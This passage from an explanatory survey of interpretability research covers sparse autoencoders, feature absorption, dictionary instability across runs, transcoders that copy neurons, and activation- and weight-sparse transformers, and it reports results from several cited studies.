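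Later comparisons were less favourable to autoencoders. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested ways of detecting 500 concepts, and several methods trained on labelled examples did better than autoencoder features. An autoencoder's main advantage is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to label.

### One concept spread over several features

If learned features worked as hoped, each would respond to one concept and no other feature would represent it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested this with spelling, where the right answer is always known. They looked for features in the language model Gemma-2-2B that indicated a word's first letter. One dictionary had separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L".

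This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, because anyone who finds both features can combine them. Shi and colleagues describe a harder case from GPT-2, in which Makelov and colleagues found that the position of a name in a sentence, a property with only two possible values, was spread over at least ten features. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts with nothing obvious in common.

Larger dictionaries tend to split features more, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they reveal finer concepts in the model, because splitting can improve the objective even when there is nothing finer to find. Makelov and colleagues generated points from two clusters in 100 dimensions. They then constructed a dictionary of 1,000 features at random, and it had a lower total of error and penalty than the best dictionary of two features.

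A learned feature can also combine several concepts. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The original feature can reasonably be called either a single concept or a combination, so the dictionary does not show what the model's basic units are.

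### General features that go silent

One feature that Chanin and colleagues examined seemed to detect words starting with S. In a sample of such words, it was active on all except "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component for starting with S. Switching that feature off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the S component from the feature, switching it off had no significant effect.

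They call this absorption and trace it to the pressure for sparsity. Suppose 25% of inputs have a general property, and 5% also have a specific property that never occurs without it. If each property has its own feature with a value of 1, the average activity is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The autoencoder can instead give the specific feature a direction that covers both properties, and leave the general feature inactive whenever the specific one is active. The reconstruction is just as good, but the average activity falls to 0.25, or to 0.27 if every column must have a length of 1.

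Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on synthetic data with these frequencies, and absorption occurred. The data had only four features, at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions, so absorption does not require superposition. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of pigs, which are always mammals. A dictionary may end up with one feature for pigs and another for all other mammals.

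In Gemma-2-2B, the average absorption rate reached about 35%, measured over the words that an ordinary classifier identified correctly. The rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. It depends on hand-set thresholds, and spelling may not be typical of other concepts. But the measure leaves out partial absorption, where the general feature is weakly active, so it may underestimate the problem.

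A polysemantic neuron would give false alarms in the engineer's alarm for text about explosives, whereas absorption would make the alarm miss texts. If a more specific feature has absorbed "dynamite", the explosives feature misses every text about dynamite, although all of its activations may be correct. The engineer would not find the gap by looking at the texts that activate the feature most, because the missed texts do not activate it at all.

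### Dictionaries that differ between runs

If a dictionary lists the features that a model really uses, training it again should produce much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights between runs. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than those trained with an activity penalty.

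Agreement between runs can be much higher in small dictionaries. Shi and colleagues cite a test by Leask and colleagues with 3,072 features, in which 94% of the features from one run had a close match in another. The 30% figure therefore doesn't hold for all dictionaries, but it comes from one closer in size to those researchers use on large models.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

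As a group, though, the unstable features covered much the same low-dimensional part of the activation space in every run. If activity varies within a plane that has no special axes, one run may produce axes at 0 and 90 degrees and another may produce axes at 45 and 135, and both pairs describe the plane equally well. An unstable feature can therefore be part of a real structure and still be no better as an axis than many other directions.

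High interpretability scores don't solve this problem. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions stayed at or near their random starting values scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The features aren't necessarily meaningless, since the rest of each autoencoder still learned from data, but the score is weak evidence that training found the right directions. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that standard measures of interpretability for image models did not correlate with one another, so a dictionary that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

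### Transcoder features that copy neurons

The most stable features may be those that match neurons the model already had. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the features of 13 publicly available transcoders with the neurons of the layers those transcoders imitate. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

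Such features were a minority of most dictionaries but were active unusually often. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 9% of one dictionary and 64% of its activations. At the same relative depth in Gemma 3 27B, the largest model tested, they accounted for 83% of activations. Requiring a closer match lowered the share of activations. Averaged over the second half of each model, it then ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven of the 13 transcoders. Neuron features were usually much less common in early layers.

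Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, with different random starting weights.

| Features in the dictionary | Recur in the other run | Copy a neuron | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About 90% of neuron features recurred, compared with only about 1% of the other features in the largest dictionary. Making the dictionary about 30 times as large only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features. The total rose to roughly 20,480, the number there would be if each of the layer's 10,240 neurons had one feature for its positive direction and one for its negative direction.

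This pattern depends on how the transcoder is trained. With another method, which gives each feature its own activation threshold, 67,000 of a dictionary's 262,000 features recurred, but only 13,000 of the 262,000 copied neurons. So most of the recurring features were not copies of neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what they were. Their results are strong evidence that neurons are among the things transcoders find most reliably, but not that neurons are the only stable structure in the layer.

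They also checked whether the features reflect how the layer computes, by comparing how the layer's output and the transcoder's output would respond to small changes in a given input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and the other features scored 0.05. Larger changes to the input might give a different result.

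To compare interpretability, they gave a language model ten passages that activated one feature and ten that activated another, then asked which feature a new passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages were those that activated each feature most strongly, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range of activation. This agrees with the studies of single neurons, in which weak activations were the hardest to describe.

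Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons for specific two-word phrases such as "social security". For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the feature in the first six layers that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated the feature most. With a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with 0% for neurons. The advantage was smaller in Qwen 3 4B, at 21.7% for the transcoder and 0.6% for neurons, and a transcoder with simpler training reached only 2.6%.

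The neurons contain information about the phrases. Eight Gemma neurons together could rank a text with the phrase above one without it at least 98% of the time, nearly as well as eight transcoder features. But the model lacks a single neuron for each phrase. The transcoder can give each phrase its own feature because it has room for many rare features.

Transcoders can also separate concepts that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer are active, none of them specific to red. The transcoder has features for red that each combine two to four neurons. This is what recoding should do, although Shabalin and Piotrowski are not sure how far the model itself treats such combinations as units.

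### What recoding costs

A dictionary requires a lot of extra training. Shi and colleagues report that training Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3.

Recoding also leaves some of the original computation unexplained. Researchers at Anthropic used ten million transcoder features to trace how the input influenced the output in an 18-layer model. Weighted by strength, 39% of the paths of influence passed through reconstruction errors, the parts of the activations that the features did not capture.

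Shabalin and Piotrowski built substitutes for MLP layers by keeping only the most active neurons and training a linear correction to their output. Transcoders reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately than these substitutes did, but the substitutes preserved the model's predictions better. So some of what a transcoder learns seems to have little effect on what the model does.

### Training a network with few active neurons

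Researchers can build sparsity into the model itself instead of recoding a finished one. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on simple children's stories. In each MLP layer, they kept only the K largest activations after the rectifier and set the rest to zero. Their main model has five layers of 8,192 neurons, and at most eight neurons per layer can be active for any one token.

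They sampled 100 neurons from each model. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to judge which of 20 new passages would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
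| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Adding neurons alone helped only a little. The unrestricted model with 8,192 neurons per layer had as many neurons as the sparse one, but they were much harder to describe. A shortage of neurons is therefore only part of the reason neurons in ordinary networks are hard to interpret. Making them easier to interpret also requires training that favours using only a few at a time.

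Neurons in the sparse model responded to things like planning verbs, loud sounds and the moral at the end of a story. Groups of them could also account for particular predictions. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons retained at least 95% of the probability of the expected word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. But children's stories need far fewer concepts than ordinary text, so a larger model might not specialise as neatly.

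The price is width. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the loss of an unrestricted one. Across 35 models, the loss approximately followed the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide would cancel the increase. Very wide, sparse layers can also waste neurons. At twice the width of the main model, with the same limit of eight, 23% of neurons almost never became active.

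Because the sparse model's neurons are known, researchers can also use it to test recoding methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of total and active features. They compared what each neuron adds to the output with the closest learned direction. The average similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, where 1 is a perfect match. So even when a layer's output is a sum of a few known directions, an autoencoder can rebuild it fairly well without finding those directions.

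### Making polysemantic neurons by compression

Korznikov and colleagues used the same layer to observe how polysemanticity appears. They trained a layer of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on activity, to reproduce the output of the 8,192 sparse neurons. For each sparse neuron, they measured how much each neuron in the smaller layer was active at the same time.

About 20 neurons in the smaller layer accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one sparse neuron, while about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one neuron in the smaller layer. These numbers are consistent because there were eight sparse neurons for every neuron in the smaller layer. If each sparse neuron has 20 partners in the smaller layer, each neuron there has about 160 sparse partners.

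One neuron in the smaller layer combined four unrelated functions from the sparse model: predicting body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". The weights of neurons in the smaller layer also resembled weighted averages of the weights of the sparse neurons whose functions they combined, with a similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

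This goes further than the toy models of superposition, because the features were learned from text rather than chosen by an experimenter. It shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons, but not that neurons in ordinary language models become polysemantic this way, because those models learn directly from text and have no sparse original to copy.

### Training a network with few connections

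In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections between units more severely than the units' activity. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. Spreading a concept over many units would use up many of the few remaining connections.

Gao and colleagues trained the models to continue Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same loss.

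The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to find where the quotation began and copies the second neuron's value to the end, where it determines the closing mark. The model maintained its performance with only this circuit and did much worse without it.

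A labelled line is defined by what receives its signal, which a person can see when a unit has few connections. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could check them all. In another circuit, the strength of one signal represents how deeply a list is nested, and the network averages that signal over the preceding text. From this wiring, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The same errors occurred in ordinary models of similar ability.

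Weight-sparse networks still don't have one unit per concept throughout. Some units in the quotation circuit responded to only one thing across the whole training data, but others did not. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also had other functions, though less so than in ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines connections instead of units and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

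These networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues struggled to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

They therefore tried combining the two approaches. They trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The method could make sparse networks useful for studying particular behaviours of larger models, but it brings back the main risk of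 recoding, which is that the translation may not match what the larger model does.
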